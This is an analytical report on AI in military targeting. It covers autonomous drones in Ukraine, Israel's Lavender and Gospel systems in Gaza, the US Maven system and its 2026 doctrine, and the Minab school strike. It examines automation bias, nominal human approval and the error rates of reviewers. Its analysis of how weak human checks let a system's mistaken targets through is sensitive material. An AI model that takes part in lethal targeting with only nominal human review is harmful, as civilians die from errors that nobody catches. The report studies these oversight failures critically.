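The later inspection could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but on a battlefield full of artillery and piloted drones it could not easily show what had caused the deaths and damage. It also could not show whether one of the soldiers had been wounded or trying to surrender. Kokhanovskyy's account does not explain what happened to the rest of the ten drones, so nobody can calculate a hit rate from it. The account is best described as a plausible claim by someone in the industry. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) presents the deaths of at least two soldiers as fact, which goes further than the evidence.

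### What is established about the Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The claim that AI guided the drone comes from a New York Times investigation of 24 August, which relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their evidence.

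The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model, and flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The data on the computer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said they found terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of objects the drone could recognize and attack.

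The officials showed reporters the wreckage of two such drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. But Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
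|---|---|---|
| A Russian drone killed three civilians | Named victims and a documented attack site | Well established |
| Nobody steered the drone by radio | No antennas and no radio signals | Strong, though it comes from one side in the war |
| Its software could recognize types of targets | Ukrainian experts' description of the code | Plausible, but dependent on those experts |
| It selected a propane tank on this flight | Inference from its software and destination | Unproven |

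The last claim is unproven because the drone never reached a tank. The Insider reports that it failed to clear a building near the gas station and exploded there. The immediate cause of the deaths beside the building was therefore a flying error, and even software that recognized propane tanks perfectly would not have prevented them.

Whether the drone selected its own target is also debatable. According to The Insider, operators directed it to a specific gas station. If the station was the target, the software only chose where to hit it, and the US definitions might class the weapon as semi-autonomous. If the target was a tank, the operators chose a location and a type of object, and the weapon was autonomous. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says they sent it only toward the station's "general vicinity," which favors the second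 reading. In either case, people endangered civilians by deciding to send explosive drones to a gas station in a city.

Bondar called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system. The evidence supports her claim fairly well, but not the broader claim that an AI decided to kill three people.

### Ukrainian policy and Russian practice

CSIS found that in 2025 Ukraine had no formal legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, although its forces kept engagement decisions with people. Speakers at Kokhanovskyy's press event said the government requires a person to take part in identifying and confirming a target but allows AI to help at every earlier stage. Kokhanovskyy said there had been no further "Terminator" missions because the Ministry of Defense banned full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. He added that officials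 were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the ban.

Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a Ukrainian drone unit that had no part in the test, gave a similar account of daily practice. In remarks that 24 Kanal reproduces, he said his unit's drones can lock onto and track targets and steer themselves over the last few meters, but the unit does not use drones that select and strike targets without an operator. He may not know the practice of every other unit.

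Meduza cites former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that Ukraine is also testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths from those attacks have been reported. The tests are hard to reconcile with a strict ban. The ministry may exempt experiments, or it may already have relaxed the rule for some places and targets. Outsiders can't tell which, because the ministry hasn't published the rule.

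Operators who must confirm each attack can still have little time to judge it. Kokhanovskyy's company is developing ALITA, a battery of 64 interceptor drones to counter Russian attack drones, reconnaissance drones and helicopters. RBC-Ukraine reports that two people would run the battery and that an operator would give the final command for each attack. In a mass raid, each person might have to approve dozens of interceptions within minutes. Such quick approval may be acceptable against uncrewed drones over empty fields, but a helicopter has people aboard and could be Ukrainian.

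Most of what is known about Russia's practice comes from wreckage that Ukraine has recovered. Ukrainian officials have described two other models with Nvidia computers, the V2U and the MS001, and say the V2U can select targets itself. Ukraine also says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. In later research, Bondar similarly concluded that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, according to The AI Policy Podcast episode *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*. Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do, but not what orders its crew had or whether someone had approved a particular target before launch.

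Meduza reports that both countries still appear to use machine vision on a large scale only for the final stage, after an operator has chosen the target.

### Is the lock the decision that matters?

Nobody can stop a drone after its link fails. Some people conclude that a human operator adds little. A manufacturer could use this to argue for relaxing Ukraine's rule requiring a pilot's confirmation, since the rule wastes every drone that loses its link before the lock. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants stricter rules instead. He argues that jamming makes human control an illusion, because only what people did before launch still affects the outcome, and the drone attacks a target that nobody has seen. He wants a treaty with enforceable obligations for states and liability for the companies that build such weapons.

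His argument fits the Bakhmut test and perhaps the Zaporizhzhia drone. It doesn't fit ordinary terminal guidance, in which the pilot selects a particular target, such as a truck, from live video after launch, usually within about a minute of impact. The pilot knows much more about that target than a Harpy operator knows about the radar it attacks. Locking on is better understood as the pilot's decision to attack that target, and losing the link a few seconds later removes only a brief chance to change it.

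But the lock's reliability depends on the quality of the video. CSIS notes that FPV pilots still widely use analog video, which is cheap and reliable but has poor resolution. If a camera's image is 640 pixels wide and its field of view is 100 degrees, a truck 6 meters long would fill about five pixels at 300 meters and fewer than two at 1 kilometer. Enlarging the picture adds no detail. A digital camera with a narrower lens would help, as would a reconnaissance drone overhead. Without either, a pilot who locks from far away may be accepting the software's uncertain identification of the object, and the pilot's confirmation then offers little protection against automation bias.

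Horowitz would place the essential decision even earlier. He told Schneider that much depends on whether a trained commander chooses to deploy a weapon in a setting the commander believes is legal. This is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible, and it could apply to the Bakhmut test too. It is a less convincing reason to do without the lock, because a commander who sends drones into a zone can judge what is usually there, while a pilot can see that the truck in front of the camera is an ambulance.

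Keeping the pilot also has practical advantages. Fully autonomous attacks risk hitting friendly troops and require elaborate planning, according to RBC-Ukraine. Glavcom reports that Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, considers human control more effective at this stage of the war, and also ethically preferable.

These arguments favor keeping Ukraine's reported rule for attacks on ground targets, even where pilots expect to lose the link. But the rule would protect people less if engineers greatly increased the lock distance without improving the link. At the speed assumed earlier, a drone that locked onto a truck from 10 kilometers away would fly for six minutes before impact, longer than the whole flight of a HARM.

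## Israel's target-recommendation software in Gaza

An Israeli intelligence officer describes approving attacks on people in Gaza after about 20 seconds, based on little more than a program's recommendation and the sound of a voice. A Ukrainian pilot, by contrast, sees a truck on video before locking onto it. The Israeli programs are decision-support systems, which the US directive does not cover. The Israeli military and the officers who criticize it both say that people approve strikes, but they disagree about what those people checked.

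Most of the criticism goes back to an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published on 3 April 2024 by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Transcend Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reprints it in full. Abraham relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that produced targets.

### From surveillance data to a strike

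The officers describe three programs. Lavender marks people, and the Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings. "Where's Daddy?" tracks people officers have already marked and sends an alert when they seem to be at home. The army combined Lavender with "Where's Daddy?" to attack low-ranking militants in the first weeks after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, according to +972 Magazine.

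Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It looks for the same characteristics in everyone else and scores almost every resident from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics such a machine could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving often, though people fleeing a war also change phones and addresses.

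Someone has to set the score above which Lavender marks a person as a target. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said his unit was under constant pressure to find more targets and lowered the threshold on days when it ran out of them. He said the target list had 37,000 people on it at its peak. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender also marked police officers and civil defense workers.

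An officer then reviewed the name. For a supposed junior militant, B. spent about 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. He did dozens of these checks a day and felt he added nothing except "a stamp of approval." Officers next entered the name into a tracking program. One officer added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

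Before a strike, software estimated how many civilians were in the house. It reduced the number of prewar residents by the share of the neighborhood that had supposedly left, so a house of ten in a half-empty neighborhood counted as five people. Officers compared the estimate with a limit, which the sources put at 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant. The bombing could come hours after the alert. In one case, a target was at home at 8 p.m., but he had left by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families were in the building.

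### How strong the sources are

Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000, and B gave most of the detailed account of the 20-second check. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims. The officers also disagree on some points. Several said the army began to accept Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war, while another said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs.

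Lavender marked 37,000 people, but the army did not necessarily attack them all. Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets of all kinds in Gaza by mid-December 2023, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

Sophia Goodfriend says in the London Review of Books that her own sources confirmed +972's reporting on three of the tools. This is strong evidence that the tools exist, but it does not establish how long officers spent on each name. UPI (2024) reported in April that the White House said it was looking into Israel's use of Lavender.

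### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), call it "completely false" that these tools select targets autonomously. They published their fullest statement in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. Their standing procedure requires a trained analyst to identify every target and an authorized intelligence officer to approve the analyst's work. An operational commander decides whether to strike, considering legal, humanitarian and policy questions as well as military ones. The procedures also require an assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike and forbid approving strikes by category.

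The IDF describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that organizes and cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. Nobody may treat a person as a target merely because he is in the database. The Gospel combines data from many sources and suggests buildings or other objects that may have a military connection. An analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion before identifying a target. The military says the tools reduce errors by helping analysts find relevant, up-to-date information. The IDF's statement does not mention "Where's Daddy?"

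In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Some of this is persuasive. An analyst with thousands of intercepted calls, satellite images and captured documents could miss the one record that clears a suspect, and software that finds it would save a life. The military may also be describing its rules accurately, even if +972's sources are right about what officers did.

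The military's denial that any program predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science center described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the army had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. His slides, which +972 Magazine obtained, show it rating other Palestinians by how closely they resembled Hamas operatives. He did not call it Lavender, so it may have been a different program, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. But his lecture is good evidence that Israeli intelligence had software of the kind the military now denies using.

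The military also used to emphasize speed. In 2023, OPB reported that the military said it used AI to select many targets "in real-time," and *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) cites a public statement about producing targets on a large scale. According to an earlier +972 report, summarized in The Conversation, the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically."

### What later reporting added

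The best later evidence comes from a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. At least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some officers would confirm someone as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied only on Lavender.

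Both earlier accounts look incomplete, since some units apparently followed something like the official procedure while others skipped it. Sixteen soldiers and officials told the Times about databases, including Lavender, that list the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. Their account is closer to the military's description than to +972's. But six officers said that some of the data was out of date, and an old phone number in an ordinary database can lead to the wrong house as easily as an inaccurate score can.

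Officers were in a hurry, Kingsley explains, because the air force went through much of its list of vetted targets within days, and five officers said that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number each day. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, military leaders had issued an order letting mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was a fighter of the lowest rank. In earlier wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. People decided to accept more civilian deaths, but long lists of recommended targets let the army act on that decision much more often.

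The software that estimated civilian numbers also had serious flaws. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate how many people remained in each, but power and network failures often made phones useless, and displaced families crowded together. US special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the estimates were badly wrong. In November 2023, the Israeli air force bombed a money changer's location seven hours after anyone had last checked it. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

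| Step | +972 Magazine's sources | The IDF | Officers who spoke to Kingsley's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a militant | Lavender's mark, plus about 20 seconds to confirm a man | Independent examination by an analyst and approval by an officer | Anything from an overheard conversation to a listing in Lavender |
| Judging civilian harm | A fixed limit for all junior militants | A separate assessment for each strike | A limit of up to 20, often with a rough estimate from phone data |
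| Checking afterward | None for junior militants | Examination of exceptional incidents, as they told the Guardian | Reviews that rarely tried to count dead civilians |

+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* draws on a database whose existence the army confirmed. The database names 47,653 people whom military intelligence considers active in the two groups' military wings. The 83 percent figure covers deaths across the whole war, so it can't show how many people died because an officer approved a mistaken recommendation.

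### What a 10 percent error rate means

+972 Magazine's sources say that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found 90 percent accuracy. The staff reportedly checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also employs police and civil servants whom the army may not lawfully attack just for working there. This is a bigger problem than the sample size, since with a sample of 300 the true error rate would probably lie between about 7 and 13 percent. The 90 percent figure also applies only to the threshold in use at the time, and officers who lowered it would have added people against whom the evidence was weaker.

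Even 90 percent accuracy would be hard to maintain. Suppose that 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents are militants and that a program marks 37,000 people, 3,700 of them wrongly. It has then wrongly marked only about one in 600 of the residents who are not militants. If that rate rises to one in 300, the number of errors doubles to about 7,400. Patriot's designers had a similar problem, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

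Reviewers are supposed to catch these mistakes. If a program makes N recommendations, a share e of them are wrong and reviewers catch a share c of the errors, then:

wrong targets approved = N × e × (1 − c)

If 10 percent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, reviewers who catch 30 percent of the errors stop 30 wrong targets and approve the other 70. The catch rates below are hypothetical and illustrate the trade-off.

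| Time per recommendation | Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Total staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 30% | 70 | Under 6 hours |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 20 | 250 hours |

The longer review takes about 244 more hours and prevents 50 more wrong approvals, or just under five hours for each one prevented. That is little time to spend when each wrong approval can kill a man and his family.

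Reviewing 37,000 names for 15 minutes each would take 9,250 hours. 100 officers working eight-hour days could finish in less than 12 days. The army had hundreds of intelligence officers looking for targets, so a staff shortage alone does not explain 20-second checks. A thorough investigation might take a full day per person, and the same 100 officers would then need more than a year. In that case, the army could have attacked fewer people.

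One officer defended the quick checks to +972 Magazine by saying that a junior militant was not worth the time. But the evidence against an obscure suspect is usually thinner and the military gain from killing him smaller, which are reasons to check more carefully. B. made the better argument that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Grief and anger do distort judgment, but that is a reason to compare the program's errors with those of careful reviewers, which the army's reported sample check did not do.

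A catch rate of 30 percent may also be too high for the check B. described. He said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and confirming that the target is male catches none of these mistakes.

### An experiment on automation bias

A reviewer who has enough time may still defer to the machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan and the United States, to see how readily people do this. Michael Horowitz's office revised the US directive.

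Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they saw a partly or wholly obscured plane for 10 or 7 seconds. After they answered, most received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, assigned at random. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and the instructions described its source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Participants could then change their answers.

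Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Advice that is right half the time will agree with a participant's first answer in about half the rounds, when there is little reason to switch. If nearly all the switches came when the advice disagreed with them, participants switched in close to half of those rounds.

The predicted chance of switching after advice from an algorithm was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round right switched after an algorithm's advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

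These results suggest that a short introduction to AI could make officers more inclined to accept its advice, and that they also need practice at the task. But the experiment did not assign anyone to training, so people with a strong background in AI may have differed in other ways. The experiment provides even less evidence about the effect of time, because the harder rounds came last and combined shorter viewing with more obscured planes, and nobody had 15 minutes to investigate.

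Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system described as extensively tested, so switching answers is not necessarily automation bias. A more useful result for targeting is that, among people who did poorly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's corrections, with accuracy rising from about 50 percent to nearly 70.

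Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary adults are suitable subjects because the personnel who identify aircraft are relatively junior and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. That is reasonable for a quick visual task, but an intelligence officer reviewing a suspected militant may have phone records to consider, a commander demanding more targets and a family's lives at stake. Participants in the experiment also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the officers in Gaza started with Lavender's recommendation and, by B.'s account, never formed a separate opinion. If anything, the experiment may therefore understate how readily such officers defer.

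### When approval is only nominal

Approval is nominal when a person formally authorizes a strike but has no realistic chance of noticing and rejecting a bad one. Too little time is an obvious cause, but more time does not always help. An officer could study a target's score for an hour without learning from it whether the phone has changed hands. But an officer might reasonably need only 20 seconds to confirm a target if he hears the man discuss his job in Hamas's military wing.

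Adding approvers doesn't necessarily catch more errors either. The Israeli procedure calls for review by an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander. If each independently caught 30 percent of the errors, about 34 of the 100 wrong targets in the earlier example would be approved. If the second and third trusted the first, 70 would be approved, the same as with a single reviewer.

Reviewers also need to learn about their mistakes. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior militants. An officer who approved the wrong man would probably never find out, and Lavender would seem as reliable as before. This encourages the same complacency seen in Patriot crews.

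An army could test its reviewers by adding names it knows are wrong to their queue, with safeguards to prevent a strike, and counting how many they reject. It could also record how long each review takes and which evidence the officer opens. The same test would suit Maven, the comparable US system, and would be far more informative than a rule that a person must approve every strike.

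## The Maven system and the revised US targeting doctrine

The US military uses the Maven Smart System, software made by the data company Palantir, to propose targets. Staff also use it to choose a weapon, obtain approval and pass the order to the unit that will fire. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to describe a future in which AI starts such actions and people monitor them. Pentagon officials still say that a human is always in the loop.

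### What Maven does in a targeting cell

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone video frame by frame. Maven has since grown into a system for targeting and managing battles, as Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains. It now combines more than 150 streams of data, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

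A targeting cell is the group of staff who turn information about an enemy into approved attacks. Suppose the cell is looking for artillery. Maven's image-recognition software highlights objects in new satellite pictures that resemble guns, and an analyst reviews them. If the analyst agrees, Maven sends the request to the people who choose targets, then to a firing unit, and then back to analysts who examine the damage. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes this sequence. Without Maven, soldiers did this work by hand, with many opportunities for mistakes.

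Maven has since taken on more of the planning. Before the war with Iran, it produced hundreds of possible targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. Anthropic's AI model Claude was part of the system at the time.

| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
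| Find and identify | Highlights objects in images and other data | Analysts accept or reject them |
| Prioritize | Ranks possible targets | Staff and commanders settle the order |
| Check legality | Shows targets and friendly forces on a map | Lawyers and targeting staff judge whether an attack is lawful |
| Choose a weapon | Compares available weapons and offers options | A commander picks one |
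| Approve | Carries the request up the chain of command | A commander or delegated officer approves it |
| Fire | Passes the target to a unit | The crew launches the weapon |
| Assess | Stores and analyzes results | Analysts judge the damage |

Probasco calls Maven a decision-support system, and the label fits because a person decides at each step. But the software influences what that person considers. An analyst may never look at a gun that the software missed, and a commander with a ranked list and little time will probably start at the top.

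### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the US cell that handled fleeting targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and was considered the most efficient in US history. A general from the corps said in 2024 that passing a target digitally took less than a minute, according to C4ISRNET.

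The corps achieved this impressive saving in exercises, some simulated and others with live fire at practice targets, whereas the Iraq cell was working in a war. The comparison also concerns efficiency, so it doesn't show which cell would approve fewer wrong targets. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. A cell in combat would have to notice such a problem before it affected a strike.

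Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. The Army has not said that 20 people would do this alone, but if they did, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time. Many dismissals would be quicker. If 900 of them took 30 seconds each, that would leave seven and a half minutes for each of the other 100 decisions. That might be enough to compare a gun with a recent photograph, but probably not to find out who uses a building.

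Use of Maven has grown quickly since then. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In 2025, the Pentagon raised the contract ceiling to over $1 billion. In March 2026, the deputy secretary of defense ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. Using one system saves staff from copying data between several, but it may also give them fewer chances to notice discrepancies between systems.

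### Its use against Iran

The war began on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Despite these rates, officers may have spent longer than 86 seconds approving each target, because planners can prepare many targets before a war and several teams can work at once. But people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into a strike on a school told Bloomberg that Maven cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours in earlier conflicts to several minutes. That work includes checking how well each target suits the aims of the operation, so Maven cut some of the time staff used to spend considering whether a target belonged on the list.

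Maven's contribution to targeting results, good or bad, is hard to assess because there are no public figures for how many targets it suggested first, how many of its suggestions staff rejected, or how long they spent on each one. In April, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, has a different objection. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory." A commander could approve 13,000 lawful targets and still misjudge whether hitting them would win the war.

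### The doctrine of April 2026

The revised joint targeting doctrine sets out how all the US armed services decide what to attack. It is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition is from 2018. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the new text, and NDTV carries their account.

In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the Pentagon describes current practice as "human in the loop," meaning a person initiates actions. It expects to move toward "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It adds that fast-moving wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

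The Pentagon also warns forces against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight." It acknowledges that depending on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them in the doctrine. In an appendix on the history of automation in targeting, it cautions that automation is "not a replacement for human thinking." Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tools they use.

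A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions significant and said they followed a process that took several years. The new edition also has more on reducing civilian harm. It isn't clear whether any of the changes reflect lessons from Iran.

### Is a person always in the loop?

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine in June, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The same day, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for managing battles and targeting. Stanley promised it would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision."

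The official's reply and the doctrine are consistent if the reply describes current practice and the doctrine's forecast describes a possible future. The Pentagon describes current practice in much the same way in both. The forecast also does not authorize anyone to field a weapon. A service that wanted an autonomous weapon to attack ground targets would still need senior review under the US directive, or a waiver.

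The word "always" sounds like a commitment, but the same department has written that it may need completely autonomous systems. Stanley's promise is harder to reconcile with the doctrine because it concerns technology that the Pentagon is still building. He could argue that a commander who chooses an area and a time limit has put human judgment at the center, but most people would take his words to mean that a person considers each target.

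Much also depends on what the Pentagon means by AI initiating "actions." The software might send a drone to take another look at a building, add the building to a list of proposed targets or launch a missile at it. Human monitoring is plainly enough for the drone flight, which could prevent a mistake. Maven already does something like adding to the target list when it generates possible targets. Only the missile launch would change the person's role from approving an attack to vetoing it, with the same problems of time and attention that the Aegis and Patriot crews faced.

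"Critical" is equally vague. Approving a strike is surely a critical decision, but the mistake that makes the strike unlawful may come much earlier, in routine work such as keeping a database up to date.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg's investigation put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. According to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child.

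Some other figures are higher. In March, Iranian officials claimed 168 to 180 deaths, which the US government had not confirmed, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). In June, ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds* (2026) put the number at more than 165. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, though it comes from one side in the war.

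The school grounds belonged to a neighboring Iranian naval base until 2015, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026). By 2017, walls and new entrances apparently separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls. Online maps labeled the site as a school, and the school had its own website. Bloomberg found that one US analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used to inform targeting. That database still listed the site as a military facility in 2026.

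A preliminary inquiry in March blamed the Iran school strike on a targeting mistake by Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East and had relied on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Centcom then appointed a general from outside the command to lead a full investigation. Officials involved told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, the Pentagon still called it ongoing, while advisers to Secretary Hegseth were telling staff that the report would come out after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions to force the Pentagon to disclose the report. As of December 2026, it is not known to have been released.

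In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission concluded that US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, which is part of the duty to take precautions. Its findings are not binding.

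Most of the evidence about the software comes from the unnamed officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg. They said the site was entered into Maven with its old military classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

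The officials and Palantir could both be right, because people can rely too much on software that works as its makers intended. The officials' account does not establish whether an algorithm or a planner put the school on the list, whether Maven misread an image, or what the person who approved the strike saw. These questions will probably stay open until the Pentagon publishes the report, and perhaps afterward if it withholds the details.

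The officials also cited the order for an overwhelming first day, which left less time to finalize targets, and cuts to the staff responsible for preventing civilian harm. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for this work by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's own team from ten to one. Nobody on these teams reviewed the school site. Such a review was customary but not mandatory, and it might not have caught the mistake. Still, the cuts contrast sharply with a software contract whose ceiling is more than $1 billion. The revised doctrine also gives more space to civilian harm, but it came after the department had dismissed most of the people who worked on the issue.

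### Why the weapons rules mostly leave Maven out

Probasco lists Directive 3000.09 first among the policies that guide the Pentagon's use of AI. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't apply to Maven, which doesn't fire anything. Maven's developers therefore don't have to get the directive's senior approvals or follow its testing rules.

The people who use Maven are still bound by the law of war and the rules of engagement. Horowitz told Schneider that separate Pentagon guidance on the use of force, rather than the directive, keeps people involved in battlefield decisions. Lawyers write that guidance, he said, and it reflects treaty obligations. He is right that an officer who approves a strike cannot escape these duties by citing what a screen showed. But the duties mainly govern the officer's decision. The officer could learn from a good test program how often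 the software is wrong, but not from these duties alone. The Pentagon's general policy on responsible AI covers such software but does not require the formal approvals that the directive does.

The exclusion has practical reasons. The corps and its contractors improved Maven in 90-day cycles, and a full senior review of every update would have slowed repairs as well as new features. Many of the 100,000 users presumably never choose a target. A narrower rule could require testing and approval only for the functions that identify, rank or recommend targets. The Senate's draft defense bill would partly do this by covering AI that the military uses to plan attacks.

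### Software that looks for mistakes

Maven could also help people reject bad targets. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for human review. In the doctrine, the Pentagon likewise expects AI to check whether data from several sources agree. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would rule it out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

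The school at Minab is an obvious candidate for such a check, since it appeared on online maps and another government system held an analyst's note about the site. Software can search thousands of targets for such conflicts without fatigue, so reviewers can spend their time on the doubtful targets.

Suppose, for example, that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that a quick human check catches 30 percent of the errors. An anomaly check that catches 80 percent of the errors but also flags 5 percent of the valid targets would flag 8 wrong targets and about 50 valid ones. Investigating each flagged target for an hour would take about 58 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the whole list.

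If the software catches a share d of the errors, the quick check catches a share c of what is left, and investigators recognize every wrong target that the software flags, then:

wrong targets approved = 10 × (1 − d) × (1 − c)

If staff stop checking the targets that the software did not flag, c falls to zero.

| Arrangement | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|
| Quick human check alone | 7 |
| Software that catches 80%, plus the human check | 1 or 2 |
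| The same software, but no human check | 2 |
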